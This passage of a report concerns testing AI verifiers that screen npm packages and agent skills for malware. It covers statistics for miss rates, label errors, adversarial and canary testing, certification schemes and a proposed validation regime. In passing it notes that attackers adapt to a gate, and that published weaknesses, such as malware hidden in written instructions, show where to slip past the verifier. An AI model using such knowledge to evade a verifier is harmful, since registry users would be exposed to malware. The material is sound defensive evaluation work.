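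A run that shows no malicious behavior is much weaker evidence that software is harmless. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidate skills they had not confirmed as attacks. Eight (1.9%) were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 missed attacks in total. If so, the process found only about two thirds of the attacks among the candidates. The true share could be lower, because 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second run. *PyFEX* reports that 59% of its malicious packages either checked their surroundings before acting or hid code where an ordinary run would not reach it.

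Human review can correct both kinds of label, but it takes time. Three experts working with Guo and colleagues reviewed 7,787 npm versions that earlier collections or security advisories had called malicious, and rejected 1,367 of them, or 18%. They spent a combined 287 hours or so, roughly two minutes per version, and were this fast because they looked only at the places that two scanners, GuardDog and OSSGadget, had marked. GuardDog was also one of the tools compared, so the labels may be slightly biased in its favour.

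Reviewers should judge each case independently, without seeing the verifier's output, and settle disputes only afterwards, as the annotators in the Monash audit did. Xiong and Zhang also kept the original labels, so other researchers can see which cases were difficult.

### How wrong labels distort the result

If a verifier misses 1% of malware and flags 1% of harmless software, mislabeled test samples can make it look much worse than it is. When 1% of the samples labeled malicious are harmless, the verifier will correctly pass nearly all of them, and the test will count these as misses. The measured miss rate will be about 2%, twice the true rate. The collection behind *PyFEX* had about this share of harmless packages, 112 of 10,920. Guo and colleagues found that 18% of labels were wrong, which would raise the measured miss rate to about 18%.

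Labelling errors can also make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 malicious packages, but the labellers mistakenly marked 100 of them harmless. A verifier that misses 80 of those 100 and 20 of the other 900 has a true miss rate of 10%, but the test will show 2.2% (20 of 900). This happens when the verifier tends to miss the same malware the labellers missed.

A test therefore can't support a very low miss rate unless someone checks every apparent miss. But checking only cases where the label and the verdict disagree favours the verifier, because nobody notices when both are wrong. *PyFEX* found the 112 wrong labels by examining its own tool's apparent failures. Most of the corrections look right, since 53 of the packages only printed text and the collection's maintainers accepted the findings. A fairer procedure would also recheck a random sample of cases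 where the label and the verdict agreed.

Researchers often leave out samples they can't label with confidence. Joyce and colleagues discarded files without a clear label, and Kan and colleagues left out apps that only one to three scanners had flagged. Arp and colleagues advise against this, which makes sense for a gate because it will have to judge such software too. A tester can keep the uncertain samples and calculate the miss rate twice, first counting them all as harmless and then counting them all as malicious. If the verifier misses 10 of 950 clearly malicious samples and passes 30 of 50 uncertain ones, its miss rate is 1.1% by the first calculation and 4% by the second.

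### The rule of three

Suppose a verifier catches all n malicious samples in a test. Its true miss rate, p, could still be above zero. If the samples are independent, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. With any higher miss rate, a perfect score would have been less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

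n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a verifier catches all 300 malicious samples in a test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples, again with no misses. The same rule applies to false rejects, using harmless samples.

Hossain and colleagues report a perfect score for SkillVetBench on 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills. The exact upper bounds are 3.8% for the miss rate and 12.7% for the false reject rate. (The paper's figure for false rejects is higher, about 15%, probably because it comes from a two-sided interval.) With only 22 harmless samples, the test can't rule out a false reject rate of 12.7%, which would mean nearly 3,800 wrong flags a day at npm's volume.

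If the verifier makes mistakes in the test, the same bound takes more samples.

| Misses in the test | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Samples for a bound of 1% | Samples for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| **1** | 4.7/n | 470 | 4,700 |
| **2** | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| **5** | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10,500 |
| **10** | 17.0/n | 1,700 | 17,000 |

IntelGuard's 98.75% corresponds to 12 misses among 959 packages, which gives an upper bound of about 2%.

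The tester has to choose the number of samples in advance, because someone who keeps adding samples until the bound looks good will eventually get a good bound by chance. Good verifiers also often fail small tests. Suppose a supplier claims a miss rate below 1% and the true rate is 0.5%. A test with 300 samples supports the claim only if the verifier misses none of them, so this verifier would fail 78% of the time. With 1,700 samples and up to ten misses allowed, it would pass about 76% of the time.

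The rule applies only to independent samples, and near-copies are not independent. A perfect score on the 2,961 packages that remained from the 10,920 behind *PyFEX* supports a bound of only 0.1%, whereas 10,920 independent packages would support 0.03%. In the collection by Liu and colleagues, a single actor made 85 of the 157 malicious skills. A verifier that caught all 157 would have a bound of 1.9% if they were independent, but 4% if the 85 were so similar that they counted as one.

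The bound is also an average over the kinds of malware in the test. If only 30 of 3,000 samples hide the harm in written instructions, a verifier that catches every sample could still miss nearly 10% of malware of that kind.

### Failure rates too low to test

An upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate is enough for some users. If one submission in 10,000 is malicious, a company that screens 10,000 packages with such a verifier has about a 0.1% chance of admitting any malware. But if npm receives 300 malicious packages a day, a 0.1% miss rate admits one every three or four days. Showing that npm would admit fewer than one a year on average would require the verifier to catch about 330,000 independent malicious samples without a miss. That is more than a hundred times the number left in *PyFEX*'s cleaned collection, and much of the malware would be out of date by the time anyone had gathered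 it.

Butler and Finelli described this problem for life-critical software. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, a single copy would have to run for about 114,000 years to complete that many hours even once. Running many copies in parallel shortens the wait, but not enough to make the test practical.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system that has run for a long period without failure has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length, if nothing else is known about it. Likewise, if every miss rate seemed equally likely before the test, a verifier that has caught 78 out of 78 malicious skills has a probability of (78 + 1)/(78 + 78 + 1), or about 50%, of catching all of the next 78. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing with other evidence, such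 as good engineering practice, helps, but not enough to establish extremely low failure rates.

### When an opponent chooses the next sample

The rule of three assumes that future malware will resemble the test samples. This is reasonable for a machine part that fails at random, but an attacker can look for malware that the verifier misses and submit only that. A verifier with a true miss rate of 0.1% on malware like the test samples would miss everything that attacker submits.

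Testing a verifier on malware collected before a gate existed may be particularly misleading. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malicious npm packages in their collection used no evasion techniques. They attribute this to the lack of mandatory scanning before publication. npm introduced such scanning in July 2026. On average, the tools in their study caught only about 52% of the malware that checked its environment before acting. Suppose a verifier catches 98% of plain malware and 50% of evasive malware. If 80% of malware is plain, the verifier catches 88% overall. If attackers respond to the gate and only 20% is plain, the same verifier catches 60%.

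In adversarial testing, testers look for such weaknesses before attackers find them. Montaruli and colleagues created a second test set by altering the malicious packages and leaving the harmless ones unchanged. This measures how well a detector handles those alterations, but a real attacker would try others. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers will adapt to the system and, where possible, giving testers full knowledge of how the system works. The operator can hire skilled people to try to get malware past the verifier within a fixed time.

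Malware altered for a test must still do harm, or a correct "safe" verdict will be counted as a miss. Zhu and colleagues disguised known ransomware, which locks people's files for payment, and ran each of the 120 new samples to confirm it still worked. They also disguised 80 harmless programs with the same tools; without these, a scanner that flagged every disguised file would have had a perfect score.

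Adversarial tests don't produce a miss rate, because the attempts are not a random sample. Their results are better reported as effort, such as the number of attempts or hours before the first success. This can be enough to choose between a verifier that the testers defeated in an hour and one they had not defeated after a month. If nobody succeeds, the testers may simply have lacked skill or time.

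### Test items in live traffic

A laboratory test can miss failures that occur only in daily operation, for example when the scanners are overloaded or a reviewer is tired. An operator can look for these failures by putting test packages among real submissions. The test packages look like ordinary malicious ones, but they steal only fake passwords, and a separate system withdraws them after the verdict so that no user can install them. They need believable names and accounts, or the verifier or the reviewers may recognise them as tests.

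Reviewing a random sample of the software that passed is another way to find misses, but inefficient when malware is rare. In the first npm example, reviewers would have to examine about 980 passed packages to find a malicious one. An operator who instead used ten test items a day would have 3,000 results in ten months.

Test items can also reveal a sudden deterioration much sooner. Suppose the operator investigates whenever the gate misses at least two of the last 30 items, which is three days' worth. If the miss rate is still 1%, any given set of 30 has a 4% chance of causing a false alarm. If the miss rate has risen to 10%, the chance of an alarm is 82%. However, the items represent only attacks the operator has thought of, so they can't replace a search for new attacks.

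Operators can also store the verifier's verdicts and compare them with malware reports published over the following months. This takes little effort and tests the verifier on real attacks, but it finds only the misses that somebody else has discovered.

### Testing again after a change

The verifier needs a new test whenever its model version, prompt or tools change. The operator can run the old and new verifiers on the same samples and look at where their verdicts differ. Suppose that, among 1,000 malicious packages, the new verifier misses 15 that the old one caught and catches 5 that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, the new verifier would do this badly or worse on the 20 disputed packages only about 2% of the time. The new verifier is probably worse, even though its miss rate is only one percentage point higher.

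A private test set also becomes less reliable with use. Each time the operator uses it to choose between versions, the choice partly favors whichever version happens to suit those samples. The supplier of a cloud model may also keep the samples and train on them. The operator therefore needs to keep adding new samples and retiring old ones.

New samples are necessary even if the verifier stays the same. Guo and colleagues found that one trained classifier's score fell from 87.15% on malware from 2021 to 39.49% on malware from 2023. Attackers had switched to short, simple code that looked more like ordinary packages, so the patterns the classifier had learned no longer applied. Language models may cope better with this change because they don't rely on the file measurements that classifier used, but an operator can find out only by testing them on recent malware.

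## Who could validate a verifier independently, and under what rules

A supplier could test its verifier on recent malware, label the samples carefully and still publish only the results it likes. Customers therefore have good reason to want a test by somebody else, but a test can be independent in some respects and not in others. It depends on:

- who pays, because a laboratory that lives on suppliers' fees may hesitate to upset them
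- who chooses the samples, because a supplier could leave out malware that its verifier misses
- who holds the samples, because a supplier that has them in advance can tune its verifier to them
- who sets the reference labels, because labels taken from the verifier's own verdicts will agree with it
- who may publish the results, because a supplier with a veto can bury bad ones

A supplier that can veto the publication of test results can mislead the public even if every test is run honestly. Suppose a verifier misses 1% of malware, and its supplier pays for five separate tests with 300 malicious samples each. Any one test has about a 5% chance of finding no misses, but the chance that at least one of the five finds none is 22%. The supplier could then publish only that test and advertise a perfect score.

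The study of ClawHub's scanners by Koc and colleagues was independent in some of these respects but not in others.

| | What happened | How independent it was |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | The researchers worked for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners | Not independent |
| **Choice of samples** | They included all but 25 of the 67,478 latest public skills | Almost no room to pick favourable ones |
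| **Holding the samples** | Anyone can download them | Outsiders can check the work, but developers can also train on the samples |
| **Labels** | ClawHub's own judge supplied them | Not independent |
| **Publication** | The researchers chose what to release, under a licence that lets others reuse it | Partly independent |

People had independently confirmed that some of the skills were malicious, but the researchers held those labels back for a later version. This did little harm, because they studied how often scanners disagree and didn't claim to measure accuracy. But the same data would be a poor basis for approving ClawHub's judge. The Monash study had independent labels, but only 276 skills.

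### Antivirus testing

Outside laboratories have tested antivirus products for decades. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, scores them for protection, performance and usability. For one report, it checked for false warnings on 500 websites and measured how much the product slowed the copying of 10,009 files. *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), by the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives, notes that two products with the same licensed engine can raise different numbers of false alarms because their settings and lists of approved software differ. For the same reason, a good result for an AI model wouldn't carry over to every gate that uses it.

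The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include testers and antivirus companies, sets rules for testing anti-malware products. Under its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), testers announce their plans at least five business days ahead and explain where their samples come from. The final report must disclose who funded the test, any conflicts of interest and what other services the tester sells. Companies may not alter a product during a test to influence the result. They can ask to be left out, but the tester may refuse, so a company can't always keep a weak product out of the results. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) follows a newer version of the standard, which may differ in places from the 2019 version.

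The rules make tests more transparent, but AMTSO states that they don't assure accurate results. They also let testers allow only paying clients to dispute results. Because wrong labels can inflate a product's miss rate, a company that is allowed to dispute them can end up with a better score than an equally good competitor that isn't. The test report has to mention this unequal access, but readers who see only the scores will probably not know about it.

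Companies that formally take part in a test gain the right to check how the tester configured their product. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists eight companies, but only Avast and Avira formally took part. The tester included the other six without their formal participation, which is good for independence but leaves more room for configuration mistakes.

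AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing In-the-Cloud Security Products* (2009) warned that testers can't freeze cloud products or rerun a test on them under identical conditions. The same is true of any AI verifier that runs on its supplier's computers.

The *Multiscanner Engine Quality Certification*, which AMTSO (2026) announced in July, comes closer to what a gate needs. It is for engines in services that combine many scanners. A laboratory measures one configuration's detection rate, false positive rate, speed, stability and file type coverage. The certificate lasts a year, and two unannounced tests during that year make it harder for a supplier to submit a specially prepared version. But laboratories test on behalf of the suppliers that want certificates, so the conflict over fees probably remains.

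### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, and some governments require it for products they buy. The supplier writes a security target, which lists the product's security functions and the threats they address. A licensed laboratory, usually paid by the supplier, checks the product against this document. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work, which makes it harder for the laboratory to please its client with a lenient report.

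Many certificates include an assurance level from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how often the product fails. The security target can also be narrow. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent, an assumption that fits the internet poorly. A certificate covers a particular version, and an evaluation can take months, so a supplier may have replaced its verifier's model by the time the evaluation ends.

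An evaluation of this kind could still test the ordinary software around the model, for example by checking whether an outsider can alter a verdict or install an unsigned update. Measuring the miss rate would require a separate test on malware.

### Aviation's rule for checking tools

Aviation has a rule for how much evidence a checking tool needs. DO-330 is a standard for tools used to build and check aircraft software. Rapita Systems, which sells such tools, says a tool needs qualification, meaning documented evidence that it works, when engineers rely on its output without verifying it. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, the aim of qualification is for the tool to provide at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

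Tool qualification has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The required level depends on what the tool does and how critical the aircraft software is. Software criticality ranges from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effects would be minor.

| What the tool does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Produces part of the aircraft software, so it could introduce an error** | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
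| **Checks software, and engineers drop or reduce other checks because of it** | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| **Checks software, and engineers keep their other checks** | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains the difference between the last two rows. Aviation requires several checks so that one can catch what another misses. Engineers who drop one of these checks because of a tool therefore need stronger evidence that the tool works. For TQL-4, the tool's developer has to describe everything the tool does and verify that the tool matches the description.

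DO-330 lets other fields set their own criteria, so a registry could borrow this logic. The level for a verifier would depend on which checks people stop doing because of it:

1. A reviewer fully examines every package and treats the verdict as advice. Nobody relies on an unchecked verdict, so the verifier needs no qualification.
2. The verifier replaces one check, such as a search for code that steals passwords, and all the other checks continue. It needs TQL-5.
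3. The gate admits whatever the verifier passes, with no review or sandbox run. The verifier needs TQL-4 if the software will do critical work and TQL-5 otherwise.
4. The verifier removes suspicious code and the gate admits the repaired package. The verifier now produces software, so it needs a level between TQL-1 and TQL-4.

Many gates with human reviewers belong in the third group. If people examine only flagged packages, as at Helsing, they can overrule the verifier's rejections, but its approvals take effect without human review. A registry can't know whether a package will end up in a game or a hospital, so it would have to assume critical use or leave the hospital to apply the stricter requirement.

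TQL-4 may be too lenient for a verifier that decides by itself whether software may run. Aviation accepts that level for tools that replace some checks while others remain, but here the verifier would be the only check. A language model would also struggle to qualify, because nobody can write down everything it does. Pothon describes a fallback for tools that lack the evidence for TQL-4: they can qualify at TQL-5 and count only for the checks they perform themselves. Under a similar rule, a supplier that disclosed too little about its verifier could sell it as an aid to review but not as a substitute.

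DO-330 also divides the work between a tool's developer and its users, who have to test the tool in the environment where they will run it. A registry would similarly have to test its whole gate, even if the model's supplier had already tested the model. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for an analysis and fresh verification whenever a verification tool approved under older rules, or its operating environment, changes.

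### What covers AI verifiers in late 2026

AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) is probably the closest thing to a standard. AMTSO's list of publications, *Documents*, gives the adoption date as 2 September. The June draft covers products that protect AI agents, including those that inspect a skill or plugin before an agent can use it. A test case normally counts only if the harm occurs when the product is switched off, which keeps broken malware from counting as a miss. Under the draft, testers should also repeat runs when results vary, report false positives separately and avoid relying too much on cases from any one supplier. Employees of antivirus companies and testing laboratories wrote the draft together, so some companies helped write the rules for testing their own products.

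A verifier for ClawHub's skills could fit these draft guidelines. An AI scanner for npm packages probably wouldn't, because the draft excludes ordinary malware protection unless it is part of a claim to protect agents. The draft also excludes backdoors planted in a model during training, unless the test involves an agent's behaviour.

No public programme appears to measure the error rates of registries' AI verifiers and publish them regularly. SecureIQLab's methodology is for products that protect AI systems, and NSS Labs (2026) announced a method for testing the security of companies' AI deployments. In April, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, was still revising a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which offers guidance on cybersecurity and AI but doesn't test products. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, mainly for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.

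European law covers some of these products but not their error rates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 lists software that searches for, removes or quarantines malware among its "important" products, some of which will need an outside assessment. The assessment covers the product's own security, and the Act doesn't limit how much malware the product may miss. The EU's AI Act has strict rules for AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but its introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. Advertising law may offer customers more protection, since a supplier that claims 99% accuracy can generally be expected to have evidence.

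Outsiders can't easily test a gate themselves, because they could lose their accounts for uploading test malware. OpenSourceMalware has asked npm for an approved way to test npm's detections and for regular reports on what npm blocks.

### A possible validation regime

No existing body seems suited to the whole job. Antivirus laboratories know how to handle malware but often depend on suppliers' fees. Universities can set their own labels but rarely have access to a live gate or the money to repeat a test every month. Governments have money and authority, but registries serve many countries, and users may not trust another country's results.

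These bodies could divide the work. A foundation would collect fees from all suppliers and large registries, hold the samples and assign laboratories by lot, so that no supplier could choose its tester. Experts with no ties to the suppliers would set the labels. The foundation would run the following regime:

1. The supplier publishes a claim that names the software and harms covered, the highest acceptable rate for each kind of error, and whether the verifier advises people or admits software alone.
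2. The foundation collects new samples every month and keeps them secret until the test. It pays for some adversarial tests as well.
3. The laboratory tests the version that customers use, without notice. The foundation publishes both error rates, with intervals, whatever the result.
4. The registry reports how many malicious packages got in and how long they stayed. It also reports how many authors appealed against a rejection, how many won and how long they waited.
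5. The supplier announces every change to the model, prompt or tools, and approval lapses unless the new version passes a test within 30 days. Attestation could help to expose changes that the supplier doesn't announce.
6. A verifier that fails loses its approval until it passes again.

The figures in step 4 can be misleading. If a gate wrongly rejects 300 packages and 60 of their authors appeal and win, successful appeals account for only a fifth of the errors. Reported malware may also rise because more researchers are looking for it, so a registry shouldn't lose its approval for that alone.

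The rule for failure has to allow for bad luck. Suppose a verifier is claimed to have a miss rate of 1% and is tested on 250 malicious samples a month. If seven or more misses count as a failure, a verifier that does miss 1% will still fail about one month in 70. The foundation could run a second test on new samples before it withdraws approval. A verifier with a 1% miss rate would fail both tests about once in 5,000 attempts, while one whose miss rate had risen to 5% would fail both about 94% of the time.

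A registry could stay open after its verifier lost approval. The verifier could go back to advising reviewers while the gate held new packages for a few days and another verifier re-examined recently admitted ones. The delay would annoy honest authors, and the registry would have a strong reason to keep a second approved verifier ready.

### Objections to such a regime

Labelling would be the main expense. If the foundation collected 250 malicious and 250 harmless samples a month, and two experts each spent half an hour on every sample at $100 an hour, labelling would cost $50,000 a month. Running a verifier on all 500 samples would cost less than $40 by Datadog's estimates. Every supplier can take the same test, so 20 suppliers sharing the cost of the labels would each pay $30,000 a year. An antivirus company could afford that but a volunteer project could not, so the foundation would need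 to waive the fee for small suppliers.

Secret samples may leak, and a verifier in the cloud has to receive each file to judge it. Using each sample for only one month's test solves most of this problem, since a supplier gains little from knowing last month's samples. New samples could still leak before the test. To detect such a leak, the foundation could split the samples at random, send half to the laboratory a week early and deliver the rest on the day. If a verifier missed 2 samples in the early half and 14 in the late half, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. A small leak would be harder to spot.

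Published results could also help attackers. They would learn little from an overall miss rate of 2%, but if a report showed that a verifier misses 30% of malware hidden in written instructions, they would know where to hide theirs. In its draft, AMTSO asks testers to give suppliers a chance to fix such weaknesses before publication, or to leave out the details. The foundation could send the breakdown to the supplier at once and publish it after 90 days. Customers would know less than the supplier during those 90 days, so the foundation should publish the overall miss rate immediately, with those misses included. Secrecy also protects a gate less than it seems to, because attackers can upload packages and see what gets through.

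The objection that results go out of date within months is the hardest to answer. It is a good argument against yearly certificates, particularly when suppliers replace their models several times a year. Monthly tests keep results more current, but 250 samples of each kind are too few to reveal a small change in the miss rate or to support a claim of a very low false reject rate. The foundation would have to combine several months of results, which it could do only while the verifier stayed the same. A supplier that changed its model every month would never collect enough evidence for that claim, so it would have to make a weaker one, change the model less often or pay for a larger test each time.
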